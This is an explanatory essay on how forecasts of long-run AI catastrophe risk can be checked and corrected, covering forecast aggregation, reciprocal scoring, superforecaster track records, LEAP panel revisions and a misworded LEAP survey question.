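AI's gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad shifted the relative odds that the 2022 tournament's experts or its superforecasters were right by a factor of 3.7. Humanity would have to come safely through about six periods as long as 2023 to 2100 to shift those odds as much. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct forecasts of long-run risk without waiting for the outcome. Most of these methods also work on capability forecasts, where researchers can use the outcomes to measure how much the methods help.

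### Medians and trend lines

The simplest correction is to combine many people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so combining forecasts helped far more than choosing the right group.

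Part of each person's error is her own and part is common to everyone. If the individual parts are independent, the average of n forecasts has

expected squared error = (shared error)² + (variance of individual errors) / n.

Averaging forecasts reduces individual errors but not an error everyone shares, and medians behave in much the same way. Suppose people forecasting a test score all overlook something that makes their forecasts 5 points too low, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. One person's typical error is about 21 points, while the average of 25 people is off by about 6. If the shared error is 30 points instead, averaging reduces the typical error only from about 36 points to 30. The tournament's AI questions look more like the second case, since experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress.

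Combining forecasts for 2100 should cancel individual errors too, but nobody can measure the shared error that remains. The result also depends on how the forecasts are combined. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate of the risk was 10%, while the mean was 18.3%. Researchers can check which method is more accurate on questions that have already resolved, but they can't do this for the risk of extinction.

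The Institute found only weak evidence that the tournament's median forecasts beat a rule predicting no change, and no evidence that they beat a rule extending the current trend. A forecaster who expects AI test scores to depart from their trend should therefore have a specific reason. Neither rule is useful for forecasting catastrophes. AI has never killed a tenth of humanity, so both rules would put the risk at zero and score perfectly every year until such a catastrophe happened.

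In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring partly because a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Some scholars would also penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates could lead to more deaths. Karger and colleagues disagree because this would reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to decide afterwards how cautious to be, given the stakes.

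### Predicting the other team

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. It works as follows.

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that have resolved.
2. They divide the forecasters into two independent teams.
3. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team.
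4. The organisers pay each person according to the squared distance between her prediction and that median, with the largest prizes for the smallest distances.

Suppose the five members of one team put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 6% and 20%, so their median is 3%. On the other team, Vera submits 4% and Wes submits 9%. Their squared distances from that median are 1 and 36, so Vera wins more, and both find out the same day.

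Vera is meant to expect the other team to look carefully for the right answer, so the best way to match them is to look for it herself. But she could also win by being lazy if everyone else were lazy in the same way. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Any of these answers is stable, because once everyone has settled on it, nobody gains by changing alone.

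Suppose Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three does. If they also expect careful people to reach the same answer, and the prize is worth the effort, the only stable answer is 500 million. The method therefore depends on recruiting some people who care about the truth regardless of the prize.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best answer is

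f = (α × T + π × O) / (α + π),

where T is her own best estimate of the truth and O is the average she expects from the others. The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased. She then has no reason to expect the others to differ from her, so O equals T and she reports what she believes.

That assumption is less plausible for AI risk. Zoe believes the risk is 12% but expects the other team to say 2%. If she cares as much about winning the prize for predicting the other team's forecast as about reporting her own belief, she will answer 7%. If she cares three times as much about the prize, she will answer 4.5%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters do not benefit from assuming that people known for their accuracy are biased. That is a good reply for questions like the ones that earned those people their reputation, but an expert worried about AI may think that superforecasters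 are accurate about elections and wrong about AI. Organisers can partly solve the problem by asking Zoe separately for her own forecast and her prediction of the other team's. She can then answer 12% and 2%, though only the second answer affects her prize.

A forecaster might also ignore evidence that only she has found, such as an article in a language few people read. Large teams make this less of a problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Organisers can discourage this by keeping team membership anonymous or adding more teams.

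To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public in June 2021 to forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told the first group that the forecasts closest to the real outcomes would win money, the second that the forecasts closest to those of a superforecaster panel would win, and the third that the winners would be drawn by lot. The median accuracy of the first two groups was almost the same (−0.53 and −0.52 on a scale where lower is better), and both beat the lottery group (−0.34). On a second measure, which accounted for people's uncertainty, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

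For forecasts a few weeks ahead, paying people to predict good forecasters' answers worked about as well as paying them to predict events. However, the 17 superforecasters who took the survey were competing for accuracy prizes. If they formed the panel, participants were predicting people who had a reason to get the answers right. Teams forecasting 2100 have no such reason when each is paid only to predict the other's answers.

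### Agreement and truth

For its long-range questions, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict others' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who did this better gave lower estimates of the risk. That would be a reason to favour the low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. Karger and colleagues cite research by Atanasov and Himmelstein in which measures of this kind helped to identify talented forecasters.

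But the result could also arise if people assume that others think as they do. Suppose everyone guesses that the group's median lies halfway between their own forecast and 5%. A sceptic who says 1% guesses 3%, and a worried forecaster who says 20% guesses 12.5%. If the group's median is 2%, the sceptic is off by one percentage point and the worried forecaster by more than ten. If the organisers had recruited mostly AI safety researchers and the median had been 25%, the worried forecaster's guess would have been closer.

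The tournament's organisers also found that the people most convinced of the danger overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk, which fits this explanation. A fairer test would score participants separately on how well they predict the sceptics' forecasts and the worried forecasters' forecasts, because doing well on both would at least show that they understand the disagreement.

The tournament's two measures of skill also relate differently to estimates of the risk. People who predicted other forecasters well gave low estimates, but people who predicted events well had no distinctive view. The second measure deserves more weight because it compares forecasts with what happened. Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth" and may come from shared misconceptions. Reciprocal scoring can discourage carelessness, but it rewards both teams when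 they make the same mistake.

### How far forecasting skill reaches

Superforecasters earned their reputation by answering geopolitical questions in tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Philip Tetlock led the research programme that identified them. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the organisers chose questions that would resolve soon, about events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (lower is better) than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market for analysts with access to classified information.

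The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 2%, well below that range, and its deadline was decades later. Tetlock and colleagues say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody had tested whether forecasters selected and trained in these ways can judge extreme risks.

Nassim Taleb and colleagues have called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" and argue that small gains in accuracy are worthless if forecasters miss a one-in-ten-thousand disaster. Tetlock and colleagues answer that society can't prepare fully for every imaginable disaster, so it has to set priorities, and those priorities depend on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Without probabilities, they argue, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a new technology.

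When real threats are rare, most alarms can be false even if the forecasters are as skilled as ever. In a hypothetical case from Tetlock and colleagues, loosely based on tournament data, superforecasters and ordinary forecasters both raise the alarm for half of all real threats, but superforecasters also raise it for 16% of false threats and ordinary forecasters for 31%. If 500 of 1,000 possible threats are real, the superforecasters give 250 correct alarms and 80 false ones. If only 10 are real, they give 5 correct alarms and 158 false ones, so 97% of their alarms are false. The ordinary forecasters still do much worse, with 5 correct alarms and 307 false ones.

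Karger and colleagues do not expect anyone to forecast reliably decades ahead. They think tournaments on existential risk are more likely to identify people who revise their beliefs well over short periods, and that finding such people would be valuable even if it improved foresight by only one to five years. On this view, people can best handle a risk in 2100 by repeatedly correcting their forecasts about the next few years, which works only if there is some warning before the dangerous developments.

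One of their proposals is to score the arguments behind forecasts. In a persuasion tournament, an argument earns credit if people who read it go on to forecast more accurately. The credit is

(old forecast − outcome)² − (new forecast − outcome)²,

averaged over readers and questions. If an argument moves a reader from 20% to 40% and the event happens, the credit is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. An argument that AI progress is about to slow down could pass or fail this test within a year. An argument that AI will develop hostile goals can be tested only if it also predicts something sooner.

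For choosing questions, they suggest dividing the difference an event makes to the average forecast of risk by the spread of opinion that remains:

evidence ratio = |average risk if it happens − average risk if it doesn't| / average standard deviation.

Suppose a panel's average risk estimate is 10% if an event happens and 2% if it doesn't, with standard deviations of 6 and 2 points. The ratio is the 8-point difference between the averages divided by the mean standard deviation of 4 points, or 2. If the standard deviations were 14 and 10 points, the ratio would be only 0.67, because panelists would still disagree widely after learning whether the event happened. The paper's example of a useless question, whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, has a ratio near zero.

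Worlds with rapid AI progress may be more dangerous for other reasons, so conditional forecasts don't show how much of the danger the progress itself causes. Karger and colleagues also have a remedy for this problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters how many Americans the disease would kill in 2020 and 2021 if the government adopted a given policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. With this wording, forecasters don't have to guess what kind of crisis led to the policy. A similar question about AI would be how high the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be if governments halved the pace of progress from tomorrow.

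### What people have revised

If a panel's members answer the same question twice, changes in the answers can't be due to new people joining. LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question, which asked about AI's impact on society by 2040. The average answer rose slightly over nine months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters also changed, from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century". The public's average hardly changed.

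Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their expected level and 11% lowered it by more than one point. These changes nearly cancelled out, and some may be noise, since a person's answer can vary slightly from day to day.

The wave's questions about AGI and METR's time horizons appear to have been new, so the forecasts can't show a revision. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives at all gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those years. The median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

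Some errors can be found before any outcome is known, because a person's forecasts are inconsistent with each other. Karger and colleagues recommend checking for consistency wherever accuracy is hard to measure. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies doubling only every two to three years after 2026. Progress could slow that abruptly, and the two medians may belong to different people, but an expert who gave both answers should be able to explain the slowdown.

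Similar checks on risk forecasts catch fewer errors. For example, a person's estimate of the risk by 2100 can't be lower than her estimate of the risk by 2050, but an estimate of either 0.12% or 20% can pass that check.

Other forecasters have changed their dates for AGI by far more than LEAP's experts changed their view of its impact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, reports that forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. The AI Futures Project's check on its own scenario, AI 2027, implied later dates instead. The group measured progress in 2025 at 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029.

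These revisions are compatible. After the same news, forecasters who start with a date 50 years away can move it earlier while those who start with one less than three years away move it later, so their forecasts end up closer together.

A consistent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to bring her AGI date forward next year, she already has a reason to bring it forward today. The median date in the AI Impacts surveys has moved closer three times running, which suggests that forecasters either were repeatedly surprised or tend to react too little to each surprise. The RAND review finds the same movement in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and treats the agreement as stronger evidence. It adds that all these methods have significant limitations and that few forecasts have resolved. People who make one kind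 of forecast also read the others, so the methods are less independent than they look.

Hardly anyone has measured whether people revise their risk forecasts along with their capability forecasts. LEAP has repeated its social-impact question, but no repeated question about catastrophe appears in the Institute's account of the eighth wave. AI Impacts has repeated both kinds of question, but with different samples of researchers. Metaculus also has both, but its group of forecasters changes over time. The closest to a direct test is the biology study in which 65 forecasters reconsidered the risk of an outbreak after seeing how little language models had helped novices, but it covered only a single year's risk from one kind of misuse.

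LEAP could fill the gap by repeating its AGI and catastrophe questions and correlating the changes in each person's two forecasts. With 264 people, the 95% margin around a correlation of zero would be about 0.12. But each measured change includes the noise in two answers. If real changes and the noise in each answer both had a standard deviation of 0.5, only a third of the variance in measured changes would be real. A true correlation of 0.3 would then show up as 0.1 and could easily be missed, though more rounds would help.

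People could also commit in advance to revising their forecasts. The RAND review recommends that governments decide now which events, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, would make them reconsider their assumptions about when AGI will arrive. A forecaster could do the same for risk by writing down what her estimate for 2100 will be if AI does this by 2028 and what it will be if it doesn't. She would then find it harder to dismiss the result as irrelevant.

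### A share reported as a probability

Sometimes the error is in the question. In 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

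titotal, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the question, the footnote describing it and the main text of the report referred to three different things:

- the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" (what LEAP asked)
- the probability that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid" (what the footnote described)
- the probability that progress will be rapid (what the main text reported)

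Here is an example adapted from titotal's. Yusuf gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, he expects 90% of panellists to recognise it, and if it doesn't, he expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share he expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the forecaster's best answer is 36%. If it used absolute error, his best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results, but neither figure is the probability he assigns to rapid progress.

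Working backwards from an expert's answer to her own probability of rapid progress is even less reliable. If an expert with Yusuf's view of the panel answers 23%, her own probability is only about 4%, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. If she instead thinks the panel will be unanimous and correct, her own probability is also 23%. Readers can't tell from the published average which view of the panel the experts held.

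Many respondents probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster has said he misread it. titotal thinks many others gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report would have been roughly right about them by accident.

A commenter on titotal's post also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, which may have pulled people's answers upwards. In that scenario, household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus's median date for a reliable general household robot was 2032. The two dates are not directly comparable, because Metaculus's question had stricter conditions.

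The Institute's researchers defended the design by arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress would be harder to score than a count of the panel's votes. They also trusted the panel more than any one expert. Ezra Karger gave the example of Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own view is useless, but his prediction of what his colleagues will say could still be informative. Karger also pointed out that an error in one question had little effect on the whole report, because each of its five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it.

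titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel completely will answer 50%. So will someone who thinks the panellists will choose at random. The Institute corrected the wording in three places, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

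titotal's proposed remedy is to ask people directly for the probability of each scenario, then ask how the panel will vote and how many panellists will agree with them if they are right. The first answer shows what the person believes, and researchers can score the others in 2030. That would make a long survey longer, but it would keep the scoring that the Institute wanted.

The mistake doesn't affect LEAP's conditional forecasts of a 2% risk of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, because each assumes its scenario happens. But it does affect any overall risk calculated from them using the published shares as probabilities. If the true probability of rapid progress were 4% instead of 23%, and the difference went to the slow scenario, the overall risk would be lower by 0.19 × 8, or about 1.5 percentage points.
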